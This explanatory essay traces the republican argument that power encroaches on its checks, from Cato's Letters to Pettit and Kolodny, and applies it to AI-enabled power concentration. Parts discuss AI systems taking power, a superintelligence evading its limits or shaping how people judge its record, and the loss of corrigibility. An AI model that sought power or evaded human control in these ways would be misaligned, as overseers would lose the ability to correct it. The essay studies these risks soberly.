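# Why concentrated power tends to grow and resist checks, and what this means for advanced AI

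## The argument in outline and where it came from

Thomas Gordon wrote in *Cautions against the natural Encroachments of Power* (1721) that power is "naturally active, vigilant, and distrustful". The essay was one of 144 that Gordon and John Trenchard published in London newspapers between 1720 and 1723, now known as *Cato's Letters*. Gordon argued that people in power use it to strengthen their position and destroy opposition, so a nation that wants to stay free must limit its rulers and keep watching them. The argument belongs to republicanism, a tradition unconnected with the US party, which defines freedom as not living under a master and judges institutions by that standard. James Madison drew on the same tradition in *The Federalist*, the essays of 1787–88 defending the US Constitution. In the 2020s the argument has returned in debates about artificial intelligence, because some researchers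 fear that a company, a government or a small group could use advanced AI to gain control that nobody else could undo.

### Cato's Letters and their readers

Trenchard (1662–1723) was a rich West Country landowner who had been writing political pamphlets since the 1690s. The best known of them argued against standing armies. Gordon was a young Scot with little money who had come to London to earn a living as a writer. They met in 1719, through what Gordon called a casual coffee-house acquaintance. Paul Meany of the Cato Institute explains that they chose their pen name to honour the Roman senator who killed himself rather than accept a pardon from Julius Caesar.

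They began writing in response to a financial scandal. The South Sea Company had taken over much of the British government's debt in exchange for its own shares. The share price soared in 1720, then collapsed, and the crash exposed corruption among ministers as well as directors. Gordon wrote in his preface to the collected edition that the letters began as a call for public justice on the scheme's managers. One early letter demands vengeance on the "South-Sea Plunderers", and another defends punishing great crimes that no existing law forbade, which is hard to reconcile with the pair's later insistence that rulers keep to settled rules. By the spring of 1721 they had moved on to free speech, arbitrary power and human nature, and Letter No. 33 followed on 17 June.

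According to the historian Fara Dabhoiwala's *Liberty, Slavery, and Biography* (2023), the column made the *London Journal* the most-read journal in Europe. In 1722 the owner, Elizée Dobrée, dropped the column and sold the paper to the government, and Trenchard and Gordon moved to a new paper. In a CJR interview, *The Historian Fara Dabhoiwala Says Absolute Free Speech Never Really Existed* (2025), Dabhoiwala said that the two men attacked the government so that it would pay them off, and that Gordon ended up as the prime minister's chief propagandist. David Cole, in *The Power of Words* (2026), replied that an author's motives do not refute an argument, which has to be judged on its merits. Cole is right about the logic. If anything, the story supports Gordon's argument, since he had listed money and dependants among the advantages of people in power, and ministers first bought the newspaper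 and later hired him.

Dabhoiwala's other charge is harder to set aside. Trenchard and Gordon constantly denounced "slavery", meaning subjection to a tyrant, yet they praised the wealth that colonial planters drew from enslaved Africans. Trenchard also invested in the South Sea Company, which traded in slaves. Cole points out that neither man owned slaves. Still, they did not apply their theory of what happens when some people hold others at their mercy to the plainest case of their time, the enslavement of Africans.

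The letters found their largest following in America. James and Benjamin Franklin reprinted several in Boston in the early 1720s, and John Peter Zenger's New York newspaper did so a decade later. Bernard Bailyn, in *The Ideological Origins of the American Revolution* (1967), ranked Trenchard and Gordon with John Locke as the colonists' authorities on political liberty. Bailyn found that the pamphleteers of the 1760s and 1770s traced every political quarrel to who held power. They pictured power above all as a trespasser, but also as an ocean, a cancer and a pair of open jaws. They considered government necessary, and legitimate if it rested on consent. They thought power was dangerous because people are bad at resisting the temptations of office, not because it was evil in itself.

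Bailyn likened this outlook to a switchboard wired so that certain combinations of events would set off danger signals. Britain's new regulations on the colonies after 1763 set off those signals. People who think this way will catch real encroachments early, but they will also sometimes see a threat where there is none, and the theory gives them no obvious way to tell the difference.

Later historians have given the letters a smaller role. Donald Lutz, in *The Relative Influence of European Writers on Late Eighteenth-Century American Political Thought* (1984), counted citations in 916 American political writings from 1760 to 1805 and found that no single European writer or tradition dominated. Lutz concluded that Montesquieu, Blackstone and Hume deserved more credit than historians had given them. But a citation count misses unacknowledged borrowing, and Bailyn records that a Boston paper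 printed two of the letters in 1748 without attribution. Heather Barry has argued, according to the synopsis at Powell's, that colonists took the two men's works out of context and learned a way of acting from them. We can safely conclude that Americans read the letters widely and shared their view of power. The claim that the letters shaped the Revolution more than any rival source is much weaker, and neither claim bears on whether the view is true.

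### The five premises

Gordon's letter is a polemic full of references to Roman emperors, and it presents the steps of its argument in no particular order. Gordon also wrote of power as though it had a will of its own, but the rest of the letter is clearly about the people who hold it. Restated in terms of those people, the argument has five premises, and the last is also its practical advice.

1. People who hold power tend to seek more of it. Gordon thought human appetites had no natural stopping point, and repeated the tale that Alexander the Great wept because there was no other world to conquer.
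2. Power supplies the means of getting more. Rulers have guards, treasure and "creatures" (people who owe their places to a patron), and usually more practice in political struggle than anyone who might resist them.
3. Holders of power therefore press on the limits set for them and remove those they can. The name for this is encroachment: the extension of power beyond its limits, often by small steps.
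4. Written limits fail unless someone is both able and willing to enforce them. Scarcely anyone, Gordon observed, willingly executes the law against himself. Madison later called a limit that lacks such an enforcer a parchment barrier.
5. Power should therefore be divided, limited in time and watched. Gordon called suspicion of rulers "a necessary and laudable passion" in the people.

Gordon's account of Nero illustrates most of these steps. The emperor ruled inoffensively for years, while two advisers, Seneca and Burrhus, restrained him and he still expected his subjects to fight back if he made war on them. He gradually learned that the people would bear anything and that the soldiers would carry out any order, and then the killing began. Gordon attributes the change to Nero's estimate of what he could get away with, not to a change in his character. The story is weak evidence because Gordon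 picked an emperor who turned out badly, but it illustrates the argument's prediction that restraint should last as long as other people can make abuse risky and should weaken when they no longer can.

The first three premises describe a loop in which each gain in power provides the resources for the next. An opponent can refute this account by showing that most rulers are content with what they have, or that holding office drains a ruler's resources faster than it adds to them. The fifth premise depends on facts about rulers and also on the judgement that abuse harms a country more than the delay and deadlock that checks cause. Defenders of strong authority have usually attacked that judgement.

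### A tendency, and two things to measure

In its cautious version, Gordon's argument is that a ruler with great power "may possibly use it well", but prudent people plan for the opposite. In the same letter he made the bolder claim that magistrates trusted with too much power "always abused it". Trenchard, in *The encroaching Nature of Power, ever to be watched and checked* (1723), suspected that there was not one exception in the world to the rule that rulers give up power only when they can no longer have their own way. A single ruler who left office freely would disprove that rule. The advice in the fifth premise requires only a tendency, which can hold despite such exceptions.

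Suppose, for illustration, that nine rulers in ten would never abuse an unchecked office, and that nobody can identify the tenth in advance. The chance that ten rulers in a row behave well is 0.9 to the tenth power, or about 35 per cent. A country that leaves the office unchecked therefore has nearly a two-in-three chance of at least one abuser over those ten reigns. If that ruler also abolishes the means of removal, the good rulers who might have followed never take office.

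Gordon answered the objection that good rulers need no restraint by saying that an honest man does not mind heavy penalties for crimes he does not intend to commit. This answer works for punishments but less well for vetoes and fixed terms, which hinder good rulers as well as bad ones.

The argument also conflates two features of government that can occur separately: how few people decide, and whether anyone can stop them. Power is an actor's ability to secure the outcomes it favours, even when others resist, a definition that Imogen Stead and Hamish Hobbs adapt from the sociologist Max Weber in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration* (2026). A check is a person, body or rule able to stop, reverse or punish a use of power. Concentrated power is the ability of one person or a small group to decide matters that affect many others, with few able to stop them, so both features need to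 be measured. Gordon named both in the preface to the letters, where he gave the foundations of tyranny as too much force in a few hands and "power without a balance".

A prime minister with a loyal majority decides a great deal almost alone, but can still lose a court case or an election. In eighteenth-century Jamaica, no single planter ruled the island, but each had nearly unchecked power over the people he enslaved. Dabhoiwala found that Gordon's own son was one of these planters. Concentrated power and unchecked power therefore have different remedies. Dividing a large holder's power among several holders increases the number of people who decide, but may do nothing for the people under them. Giving a court authority over the holder adds a check without changing how many people decide.

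### The question about AI

A frontier AI developer is an organisation, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, that builds the most capable AI models. These developers' models answer questions and now also work as agents, meaning they carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision, alone or in large teams. They often finish software work that would take a skilled person a day or more.

Few organisations can afford to compete at this level. By one estimate, training xAI's Grok 4 cost $480 million. Even fewer companies supply the hardware. Stead and Hobbs report that Nvidia's chips made up 83 per cent of the AI chip market by value in the first quarter of 2026, that the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures around 90 per cent of the world's most advanced semiconductors, and that Amazon, Microsoft and Google control over two-thirds of the world's AI computing capacity. These figures measure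 how concentrated the resources are, but not whether a regulator, a court or a rival could stop any of those companies from misusing its position.

AI-enabled power concentration is a process in which AI lets a small group of people gain large, unchecked power over everyone else. Rose Hadshar's *Extreme power concentration*, a profile for the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, did much to popularise the term. Hadshar considers the process complete only when a handful of people make all the important decisions about the future. A group that used AI to seize a single government would not yet have reached that point, since no institution today, including the most powerful government, makes all such decisions. Such a seizure could still be a large step towards it, or the last step if power were already very concentrated. Hadshar thinks extreme concentration of this kind is far from guaranteed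 but likely enough to be very concerning.

Stead and Hobbs define the extreme case by three conditions: AI enables one actor or a small group to acquire power, they use that power to severely disempower a majority of people, and the result becomes so entrenched that nobody can meaningfully contest or reverse it. The first and third conditions closely match Gordon's second and third premises. AI might add a way for rulers to manage without the many people whose cooperation they have always needed.

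Three kinds of power holder come up in this debate: companies, governments and AI systems. Companies currently have the most advanced AI. Boards and senior executives check their leaders from inside the firm, and courts, regulators and competitors check them from outside. Gordon's premises are mostly about magistrates, but the argument has also been applied to companies, since the letters began with the directors of one and the ministers who had dealings with them.

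A government starts with less advanced AI than a company but more power of other kinds, including an army, a police force and the authority to make law. Hadshar expects governments to seek more control over AI as it grows more capable, and perhaps to merge its development into one project. The line between government and company could then blur. In Hadshar's hypothetical scenario, a council of officials and executives runs all American AI development. One company has only three of the nine seats, but it supplies the council's security systems and AI advisers, and its executives eventually get their way on every major decision.

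The third possibility is that no human holds the power, because AI systems have taken it or people have gradually handed it to them. 80,000 Hours treats this as a separate problem, though Hadshar concedes that many scenarios would involve both human and AI holders. Gordon's argument applies only partly to this case. His first premise rests on human passions, and the lives of rulers such as Nero are not evidence of a machine's motives, so that premise would need separate evidence about how AI systems behave. His premises about means and enforcement apply to human and AI holders alike.

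Who holds power matters in practice because a check on one holder can strengthen another. In Hadshar's example, closer government oversight of AI companies would make it harder for a company to seize power but could make it easier for the officials overseeing them to do so.

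## Why unchecked power is an injury even when it is used kindly

Gordon argues for restraining rulers mostly because of what they are likely to do. Republican writers also object that people who live at someone else's mercy are unfree, even if that person always treats them well. This objection matters for AI because a company, an official or a machine that gained great power might turn out to be benevolent.

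### The kindly master

The standard example is a slave whose master happens to be kind. The law allows the master to treat the slave more or less as he pleases, even to whip him on a whim, but the master leaves him alone.

Whether this slave has any freedom depends on what freedom is. Isaiah Berlin gave the usual modern answer in *Two Concepts of Liberty*, his 1958 inaugural lecture at Oxford, where he described people as free to the extent that nobody interferes with their choices. He called this "negative" liberty and favoured it over "positive" liberty, or self-mastery, which he distrusted because it could excuse coercing people for the sake of what they supposedly really wanted. He compared options to doors, all of which are open to a free person, including those she doesn't want to go through. By that measure, the kind master's slave has a good deal of freedom.

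According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Republicanism*, defining freedom as the absence of interference leads to conclusions that many people find hard to accept. Under that definition, a kind master's slaves are freer than a cruel master's, even though both masters have the same rights. A slave who learns to read his master's moods, and so avoids trouble, becomes freer as his skill improves. A colony neglected by its imperial rulers loses freedom if it wins independence and sets up a more active government of its own. Frederick Douglass, who had escaped from slavery, wrote that "it was slavery—not its mere incidents—that I hated".

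The philosopher Philip Pettit is a leading proponent of the alternative. In *Republican Freedom in Choice, Person and Society* (2024), he adds a doorkeeper to Berlin's picture. Republican freedom requires that every door be open and that no one be able to shut any of them at his own discretion. If a doorkeeper has that power, anyone who walks through an open door does so by his permission.

### Pettit's definition and Skinner's history

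Pettit calls the slave's condition domination, which means being subject to someone's unchecked capacity to interfere, whether or not they use it. *Digital Domination* (2025), Matthew David Hamilton's essay on AI and republican liberty, uses Pettit's 1996 definition, under which one party dominates another to the extent that it can interfere "with impunity and at will" in choices that the other is in a position to make. Interference includes removing an option, penalizing it, or misrepresenting it through deceit or manipulation. Domination lessens as interference becomes more difficult or dangerous for the powerful party.

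The definition would be too broad if it covered every choice, so Pettit concentrates on basic liberties such as speech, association, movement and changing jobs. He considers people protected enough, though not perfectly safe, when they can look one another in the eye without good reason for fear or deference, which he calls the eyeball test. A worker whose boss is free to fire her for her political opinions fails this test, even if the boss never would.

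Interference can also occur without domination. In another of Pettit's examples, Andrea gives Bob the keys to her alcohol cupboard and tells him to return them only on 24 hours' notice, however much she pleads. If she asks for them that evening and Bob refuses, he interferes with her choice, but on her instructions. Republicans want citizens to control the state roughly as Andrea controls Bob. Berlin thinks every law takes away some freedom, even a law worth having. Republicans think a law curbing the power of husbands or employers can add to freedom, if citizens control the government that makes it.

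In his 2001 lecture *A Third Concept of Liberty*, the historian Quentin Skinner argued that Berlin had overlooked an old view that living subject to the will of others is itself a loss of liberty. The view goes back to Roman law, which divided people into free citizens and dependent slaves, and English republicans took it up in the seventeenth century. Joseph Priestley was still using it in 1769, when he said the lightly governed American colonists lived in servitude because a parliament that could take one penny from them could take their last. Pettit places *Cato's Letters* and *The Federalist* in the same tradition, though he warns that its members understood freedom in somewhat different ways.

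Skinner blames Thomas Hobbes and later the utilitarians for displacing this idea, according to a London Review of Books review of his *Liberty before Liberalism*. The utilitarian William Paley objected in 1785 that the older definitions made civil freedom depend on something "unattainable in experience" and would raise hopes that nobody could satisfy. His remark suggests that at least some critics dropped the idea because they thought governments could not meet its standard, though this history doesn't settle whether they were right to drop it.

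### Carter and Kramer: only the probability matters

Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer argue that a careful account of non-interference, one that considers combinations of options, already covers everything worth saying about the slave. *Counter-Control & Republican Democracy*, a conference paper, quotes Kramer as saying that a person's overall freedom depends largely on which opportunities he can take together. Under most masters, a slave can speak his mind or escape a whipping, but not both, so he is unfree by Berlin's own standard. How unfree he is depends on how likely the master is to react. If the master is so gentle that nothing would provoke him, the slave has lost very little freedom in this respect, whatever else is wrong with slavery.

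Republicans reply that improving the master's character, as the old books of advice for princes tried to do, and reducing his power can both make interference unlikely, but that only reducing his power makes the slave freer. Pettit argues in *Domination and Subordination* (2026) that people who might one day acquire a master have reason to worry in proportion to the chance of it. Those who already have one can worry about what he will probably do, but they also have a complaint about the power itself, which remains however unlikely he is to interfere.

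This mostly restates the disagreement, since Carter and Kramer deny that anything is left to complain about once we have counted all the likely effects. Some familiar republican examples do not settle it either. Hamilton mentions a wife who praises a belligerent husband to avoid his temper, but Carter and Kramer can count that as an effect too, because she has to flatter him to be left alone.

A better test case is a master whom nobody needs to flatter. Suppose he legally frees his slave, whose daily life then goes on exactly as before. Most people would say that the freed man gained something important. Carter and Kramer can say that he gained insurance against the master dying, going bankrupt or changing his mind. That insurance is very valuable when the master is human, so both sides would free the slave. They disagree in practice only if someone's good conduct is both assured and permanent,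 which no human master can offer.

Republican theorists also take probability into account. Frank Lovett and Pettit, in *Preserving Republican Freedom*, want institutions that make non-domination itself as likely as possible. Cécile Laborde (2024), in *Being Free, Feeling Free*, describes the unfree as people subject to a risk of arbitrary interference, and asks which beliefs about that risk the evidence supports. Still, non-domination is not the only thing worth wanting. Few people would choose to live under rules that regulated every detail of their lives, even if the rules were fair and well known and left nobody at anyone's mercy.

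### Kolodny: someone could always dominate you

Niko Kolodny objects that nobody could ever be free in the republican sense. Republicans hold that a capacity to interfere is enough for domination, however unwilling its holder may be to use it, and that groups can dominate as well as individuals. But your neighbours could overpower you if they all joined forces, and no constitution can change that. Kolodny concludes that the two assumptions together "close off all avenues of escape", so everyone is always dominated, in a free country as much as in a tyranny.

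The republican answer is that a group which might form is not yet an agent with power over anyone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Domination* (2018) gives the example of students in a lecture hall, who could drive out their professor together, but none of whom has any reason to expect the others to join in. It contrasts them with the diners in an expensive restaurant when a homeless man comes in to use the toilet. Even if the diners are strangers, each can count on the others and the staff to support throwing him out. The diners therefore do have power over him, and Lovett calls such people a latent team.

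Thomas Simpson found a harder version of the problem in republicans' reliance on the people to check the state. A public strong enough to control a government is also strong enough to crush any single citizen, and nobody checks the public. Kolodny adds that the public need only stand aside and let the state crush the citizen. Pettit replies that the public can act together only in ways set in advance, such as elections, lawsuits and protests. Similarly, drivers jointly avoid collisions by following the rules of the road, but those rules give them no way to jointly attack cyclists.

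This reply works well for scattered strangers but less well for a party that keeps winning elections, because the party has leaders and can make new plans. Pettit has to rely instead on independent courts and divided powers to restrain such a party. The reply also makes domination depend on how easily people can coordinate, which is a matter of degree. Kolodny is probably right that nobody can escape domination altogether, but a citizen with courts and elections is far less exposed to it than the subject of an absolute ruler.

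In *Individualism, Systematic Domination, and Democratic Representation* (2025), Kolodny offers a different diagnosis, calling concern about domination an "unstable amalgam" of a wish for protection from invasion and an objection to social hierarchy. He emphasizes hierarchy, in which some people rank as the inferiors of others. Pettit objects that goodwill could then solve the problem. On Kolodny's account, Torvald in Ibsen's *A Doll's House* could stop subordinating his wife Nora simply by declining to use or endorse the power the law gives him over her.

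These accounts have different implications for AI. Kolodny holds that only natural persons can be each other's superiors or inferiors, so a machine governing by itself would subordinate nobody, though any executives who controlled it could. Pettit's account has no such restriction.

### Kindly rule by AI

Hamilton applies Pettit's definition to the algorithms that select advertisements and social media posts. The companies behind them can influence what users see and believe, and users have few ways to hold them to account. Hamilton acknowledges research that has dispelled some of the fears about social media algorithms, but maintains that the ability to influence people compromises their liberty even if no one uses it. In one of Hamilton's examples, Victor Miller used ChatGPT to build a chatbot candidate for mayor, until OpenAI cut off his access. Hamilton allows that the decision may have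 been reasonable, but objects that a private company made it without answering to the voters.

Another of Hamilton's examples stretches the idea of domination too far. A man shopping online for an engagement ring opens a private browser window so that targeted advertisements will not spoil the surprise. He is adjusting to a power he does not control, but this takes almost no effort and no basic liberty is at stake. If this counted as domination, nearly everything would. Hamilton also proposes explanations of recommendations that users can override, and supranational bodies able to hold multinational companies to account. These remedies fit the political cases better.

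Hamilton also reports a contrary view from Jacob Sparks and Athmeya Jayaram, who argued in 2022 that automated government could reduce domination, because algorithms have no will, leave less to officials' discretion and do not get hungry or proud. They added that citizens must be able to contest the results. The claim that algorithms have no will fits a formula for scoring loan applications, but it is doubtful for AI agents, because Pettit counts any system as an agent if it reliably pursues a goal across varying circumstances, guided by its representation of those circumstances.

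In *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, Tony Rost (2026) considers the extreme case of a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human or human institution. It has a limited job, such as verifying treaties. Humans may override or dissolve it, and its mandate must be renewed regularly. Rost also assumes that it sincerely tries to do its job, so it is like a kindly master whose power has constitutional limits. Rost tests it against six conditions that we normally expect unelected authorities to meet.

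| Condition | What it requires | The difficulty | Rost's classification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy | Citizens can assess the reasons for decisions | Human minds may be unable to follow the reasoning | Structural failure; needs new theory |
| Non-domination | People can contest and override decisions | The gap in ability itself confers uncontrolled power | Structural failure; needs new theory |
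| Subsidiarity | Higher bodies act only where lower ones cannot | The AI does everything better, so its remit keeps growing | Structural failure; may be fixable by design |
| Resilience | Failures stay contained | One system is a single point of failure | Structural failure; may be fixable by design |
| Accountability | Overseers can inspect, question and punish | Overseers may not understand the answers | Depends on technical progress |
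| Corrigibility | People can correct the system or shut it down | Nobody has shown how to bind a system able to evade its limits | Depends on technical progress; contested |

The suggested design fixes are familiar ones. Independent reviewers could enforce the limits of the mandate, and several AI systems could check one another.

Rost's most useful observation is that these safeguards can fail together. A central bank that explains itself badly can still answer to legislators, who can replace its leaders. But with a superintelligence, legitimacy, accountability and non-domination all depend on whether humans can judge what the system is doing, so if they lose that ability, they lose all three at once.

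A critic might say that Rost guaranteed the result by drawing the conditions from democratic and republican theory. Rost replies that the same framework gives mixed verdicts on existing institutions. That is a fair answer, but it will not persuade anyone who agrees with Carter and Kramer that non-domination is not a separate requirement. The verdict on non-domination also seems too strong, because an AI that people could reliably shut down would not have impunity, however intelligent it was. People would still need to know when to shut it down, so meeting the non-domination condition depends heavily on corrigibility and on understanding the system. A human ruler with brilliant AI advisers raises no such theoretical puzzle, because he is an ordinary master with better tools, and the ordinary remedies apply to him for as long as they still work.

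Suppose such a ruler, or the AI itself, governs superbly for fifty years, jails no critics, and cannot be removed. If there were overwhelming evidence that this would continue, Carter and Kramer would have to say the citizens had lost almost no freedom. Pettit would say they were like the slave with the kind master, because they would keep every liberty only by permission. The same would be true of people living under an AI company whose leaders had adopted humane rules that only those leaders could change.

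Carter and Kramer's position is comforting only if we have a trustworthy estimate of how the ruler will behave. Rost points out that a vastly more capable agent could shape the measures people use to judge its record. For human rulers, the estimate depends largely on how holding power affects people.

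## Why those who hold power seek more of it

Republican writers gave several reasons why rulers would want more power than they have, often without distinguishing them. One is that people come to love power, and love it more as they exercise it. Another is that power corrupts the character or judgement of whoever holds it. A ruler may also stay in office out of fear, because stepping down would leave him at the mercy of enemies he made there. Finally, the people who want power most are the most likely to get it.

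All four causes can operate at once, but they call for different precautions. Short terms help if holding office corrupts people slowly, but they help much less if only power-hungry people seek office. The promise of a safe retirement lets a ruler who is afraid to leave office step down, but it will not tempt one who loves ruling. The difference matters for AI too, because a machine with no appetite for power might still be in a position where gaining it is advantageous.

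### Appetite and fear

Gordon relied mostly on appetite to explain why people seek power, while Thomas Hobbes stressed insecurity. In *Of the Difference of Manners*, the eleventh chapter of *Leviathan* (1651), Hobbes attributed to everyone a "restless desire of power after power" that ends only when they die. He used "power" for any means of getting what one will want later, including money and friends, so this desire is not necessarily a desire to rule. Hobbes argued that even someone who would be content with moderate power has to seek more, because otherwise he cannot be sure of keeping what he has. Kings therefore secure their power with laws at home and wars abroad.

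Hobbes also wrote that once kings have secured their power, some want fame from new conquests, but others want ease and pleasure, or flattery for their skill at some art. So he expected at least some rulers to stop seeking power once they felt safe, which they would not do if the love of power simply grew with use.

In a letter of 1723, Trenchard made the republican argument that rulers hold on to power partly out of fear. A man with unlimited power, he wrote, will never care to part with it and "will rarely dare". Even a well-meaning ruler makes enemies, and comes to believe that only his power protects him from them. Emergencies and opposition then push him into measures he never intended and might once have abhorred. Each measure presumably makes him more enemies, which makes it more dangerous to give up power. A ruler could become a tyrant this way even if he wanted little more than to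 survive.

### What happens to rulers who leave

Trenchard appealed to "infinite examples" without counting them, but political scientists have since counted cases. *Introducing Archigos*, by Goemans, Gleditsch and Chiozza, describes a data set covering the political leaders of 188 countries between 1875 and 2004. Leaders' fates depend heavily on how they lose office. About 8 per cent of those who left in a regular manner suffered exile, jail or death, compared with 80 per cent of those who left irregularly, for instance through a coup.

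The danger also varies by region. Democratic Audit's *It's distasteful* (2016) reports that since the end of the Cold War, 23 per cent of deposed African rulers went into exile, around 8 per cent went to jail and 5 per cent were killed. Across all non-Western countries since 1989, 6.5 per cent of departing rulers went to jail and 2 per cent were killed. By contrast, Bill and Hillary Clinton earned $140 million from speeches in the United States between 2007 and 2015.

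Exile may not belong in the same category as prison and death. *Life after exile* (Hidaka, Kubota and Yukawa, 2025) introduced a data set on what became of exiled leaders. Their fates vary widely, and exile does not generally work as a punishment. If exile is not counted as harm, the share of deposed African rulers who came to harm falls from 36 per cent to about 13 per cent. Losing office still carries a serious risk.

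These figures only partly support the fear explanation. Regular exits are fairly safe on average, but that average combines prime ministers in settled democracies with dictators who could be punished for much of what they did in office. On the average alone, a ruler who expects a coup eventually would seem to do better by retiring now. However, the rulers with the most to fear are also likely to stay until they are forced out, so we cannot tell from the totals how they would have fared if they had left early.

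In *Dealing with Dictators*, Albertus and Menaldo (2014) studied transitions to democracy from 1875 to 2004 and found that outgoing dictators were less likely to face severe punishment if they left their own constitution in force. The result held when they used instrumental variables, a statistical method for separating causation from correlation. If rulers stay in office because they fear punishment, allowing them to leave such a constitution should persuade more of them to step down, but the new democracy then starts under rules that its former dictator chose.

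Trenchard doesn't seem to have noticed that this is a problem for one of his own remedies. In the same letter he praised the Romans for making magistrates account for their conduct as soon as they left office, and for confiscating the estates of those they condemned. A ruler who expects to be tried when he leaves office has another reason to stay. Some ancient writers thought that Julius Caesar marched on Rome partly because his enemies planned to prosecute him once he gave up his command. Trenchard could answer that Roman consuls served for only a year and so had little time to become too powerful to put on trial. That is reasonable, but it means that punishment after office works best against people who never had much power to resist it.

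### Corruption, according to Acton and Gordon

The best-known statement of the corruption explanation comes from letters in which Lord Acton and Mandell Creighton argued about how to write history. Creighton, a clergyman who edited a historical journal, had invited Acton, a Catholic historian, to review his *History of the Papacy*, and Acton wrote a harsh review.

In his letter of 5 April 1887, in the *Acton-Creighton Correspondence*, Acton objected that Creighton had treated the later medieval papacy as tolerant and enlightened, even though the popes of that period had set up the Inquisition, with its own courts, officials and laws. Creighton thought historians should not look down on people in authority. Acton replied that any presumption should be against those who hold power, and should grow stronger as their power increases, because historians must make up for the law's failure to hold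 the powerful responsible. He then wrote that "power tends to corrupt and absolute power corrupts absolutely".

Lord Acton meant his remark that power tends to corrupt as a caution to historians against softening their judgements, though he also abhorred state absolutism (Acton Institute, 2017). A presumption against the powerful can be sensible even if some of them are innocent. But Acton went further, claiming that "Great men are almost always bad men", even when they have influence without authority, and that authority makes them worse. His claim combines two explanations. Selection would explain why great men are bad before they hold office, and corruption why they get worse afterwards. Acton's evidence was a list of rulers' crimes, such as the report that Elizabeth I asked a gaoler to murder Mary, Queen of Scots. Such a list cannot separate the two explanations, because it does not show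 how those rulers would have behaved as private citizens.

Gordon had suggested that power might corrupt rulers through flattery. In another of Trenchard and Gordon's collected letters, published a week after the one on encroachment, he asked how a man with no superiors could ever learn the truth when few people dare to tell it even to their superiors. Flattery, he thought, "has made good princes bad, and bad worse". Nero was terrified when he ordered his mother's murder and expected resentment, but everyone congratulated him, and he gave up all restraint. On this account, a ruler's character matters less than the information that reaches him, and a free press or a blunt adviser might help.

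### Experiments on power

To tell whether power corrupts people or corrupt people are more likely to gain power, researchers have to assign power at random. Bendahan, Zehnder and colleagues did this with Swiss business students and real money in *Leader corruption depends on power and testosterone* (2015).

In one experiment, 162 of 478 students became leaders, and each decided once how to pay either one or three followers. The default payment slightly favoured the leader. A second option evened out the payments and increased the total. An antisocial option gave the leader 50 extra points but cost the followers 60. Some leaders could also choose a more extreme version that gave them 150 extra points and cost the followers 180. The predicted probability of making an antisocial choice was 39 per cent for leaders with one follower and three options, and 78 per cent for those with three followers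 and four options.

The second experiment followed 168 leaders through 15 rounds. Beforehand, the researchers asked all participants what a responsible leader should do, and only about 3 per cent endorsed the antisocial option. Everyone learned the result. The researchers then gave 72 randomly chosen leaders two extra followers after the fifth round, and the extreme option after the tenth. Among leaders who had not endorsed the antisocial option, 47 per cent of those with low power never chose it in the last ten rounds, compared with 19 per cent of those with high power. Leaders who scored higher on a test of honesty behaved better at the start, but honesty did not protect them from the effect of gaining power.

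These are large effects, and random assignment rules out the possibility that worse people ended up with more power. But the experiments are weaker evidence of a change in character than the word "corruption" suggests. The extreme option tripled the reward for behaving badly, so a leader who refused 50 points but took 150 may have had the same morals throughout and faced a bigger temptation. Adding followers also spread the harm. Under the ordinary antisocial choice, three people each lost 20 points instead of one person losing 60. In the second experiment, the extra followers alone made only a small difference, just short of statistical significance, and the clear increase in antisocial behavior came with the extreme option.

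The distinction may not matter much when designing a government. Real offices also bring larger temptations and more distant victims than the experiments did, and a rule that limits what officials can take would help whether or not their character has changed. The distinction matters more for Gordon's first premise. The leaders in these experiments could take more money, but they had no way to acquire more power. The results therefore support the claim that people abuse power when abuse pays better, but don't show whether having power makes people want more of it.

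Power does not affect everyone in the same way. *Does power corrupt or enable?* (DeCelles, DeRue and colleagues, 2012) combined a survey of working adults with a laboratory experiment and found that feeling powerful went with more selfish behaviour among people who cared little about being moral, and with less among people who cared a great deal. Bendahan and colleagues did not find that honesty offered similar protection. The two studies measured different traits, and the first examined the feeling of power, whereas the second gave people control over others' pay.

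Many psychologists have studied power through priming, in which participants remember or imagine being powerful and then perform a task. A weakness of this method is that participants may guess what the researcher expects and act accordingly. Khademi, Schmid Mast and colleagues (2021), in *The problem of demand effects in power studies*, cite a review of 399 experiments in which 54 per cent of the manipulations used priming. In their own study of 1,632 people, priming made participants more likely to guess the hypothesis. People with power also described themselves as slightly more willing to take risks, but did not take significantly greater risks when their choices had real consequences.

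Other results in this field have also failed to hold up. According to FORRT's *Power and Perspectives Not Taken*, a large replication project found no evidence that power makes people worse at seeing other people's points of view. In two of the three preregistered studies in *Does the Sense of Power Influence Reputational Concern?*, priming did not make people feel significantly more powerful. Two preregistered replications in *Social Status and Unethical Behavior* found no evidence that people of higher status behave less ethically, contrary to famous field studies.

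The experiments by Bendahan and colleagues avoid the worst of these problems because they used real power and real money. Their finding that power had its strongest effect on leaders with high testosterone is less secure. A trial of 1,000 men in *Investigating the effects of single-dose intranasal testosterone on economic preferences* found that a dose of the hormone had no effect on fairness or altruism. The trial does not directly refute their finding, since Bendahan and colleagues measured natural testosterone levels rather than giving people the hormone.

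### Selection

Random assignment makes these experiments useful, but it also removes selection, and outside the laboratory hardly anyone receives power at random. Bendahan and colleagues acknowledge that corrupt people may seek power, which makes it hard to tell whether office corrupted real officials.

Selection could make people who crave power much more common in high posts, even if holding power doesn't make anyone crave it more. As an invented example, suppose that one person in ten craves power, that such people are five times as likely as others to compete for a post, and that every competitor has an equal chance of winning. People who crave power would then hold about 36 per cent of posts. If the people in those posts competed for higher ones in the same way, those who crave power would hold about 74 per cent of the higher posts. Voters or hiring committees might counteract this effect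 by rejecting candidates who seem too eager.

Selection also continues after someone takes office. A ruler who neglects his own position may lose it to a rival who does not, so the rulers who last will tend to be those who guard and extend their power, whatever their reasons. The Athenians filled most of their public offices by lot, which prevents the ambitious from crowding out everyone else when officials are chosen. A lottery doesn't prevent officials from trying to stay in office, so the Athenians needed short terms as well.

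### Rulers who resigned

Trenchard claimed that rulers give up power only when they can no longer have their own way. The Roman dictator Sulla, the emperor Diocletian and the Habsburg emperor Charles V all resigned, which might seem to contradict him, but he attributed their resignations to "pique and discontent". He was certain that none of the three resigned for the good of his people.

Sulla's case fits the fear explanation better than it fits Trenchard's. By the time he retired, he had killed many of his opponents, rewritten the constitution and settled his soldiers on land across Italy, leaving few people who could have punished him. Diocletian's case is harder to classify. He abdicated in 305, after a serious illness, and a hostile Christian writer claimed that a junior emperor had bullied him into it. But when his former colleagues asked him to return three years later, he refused.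 If twenty years of rule had increased his love of power, he should have found the offer difficult to resist.

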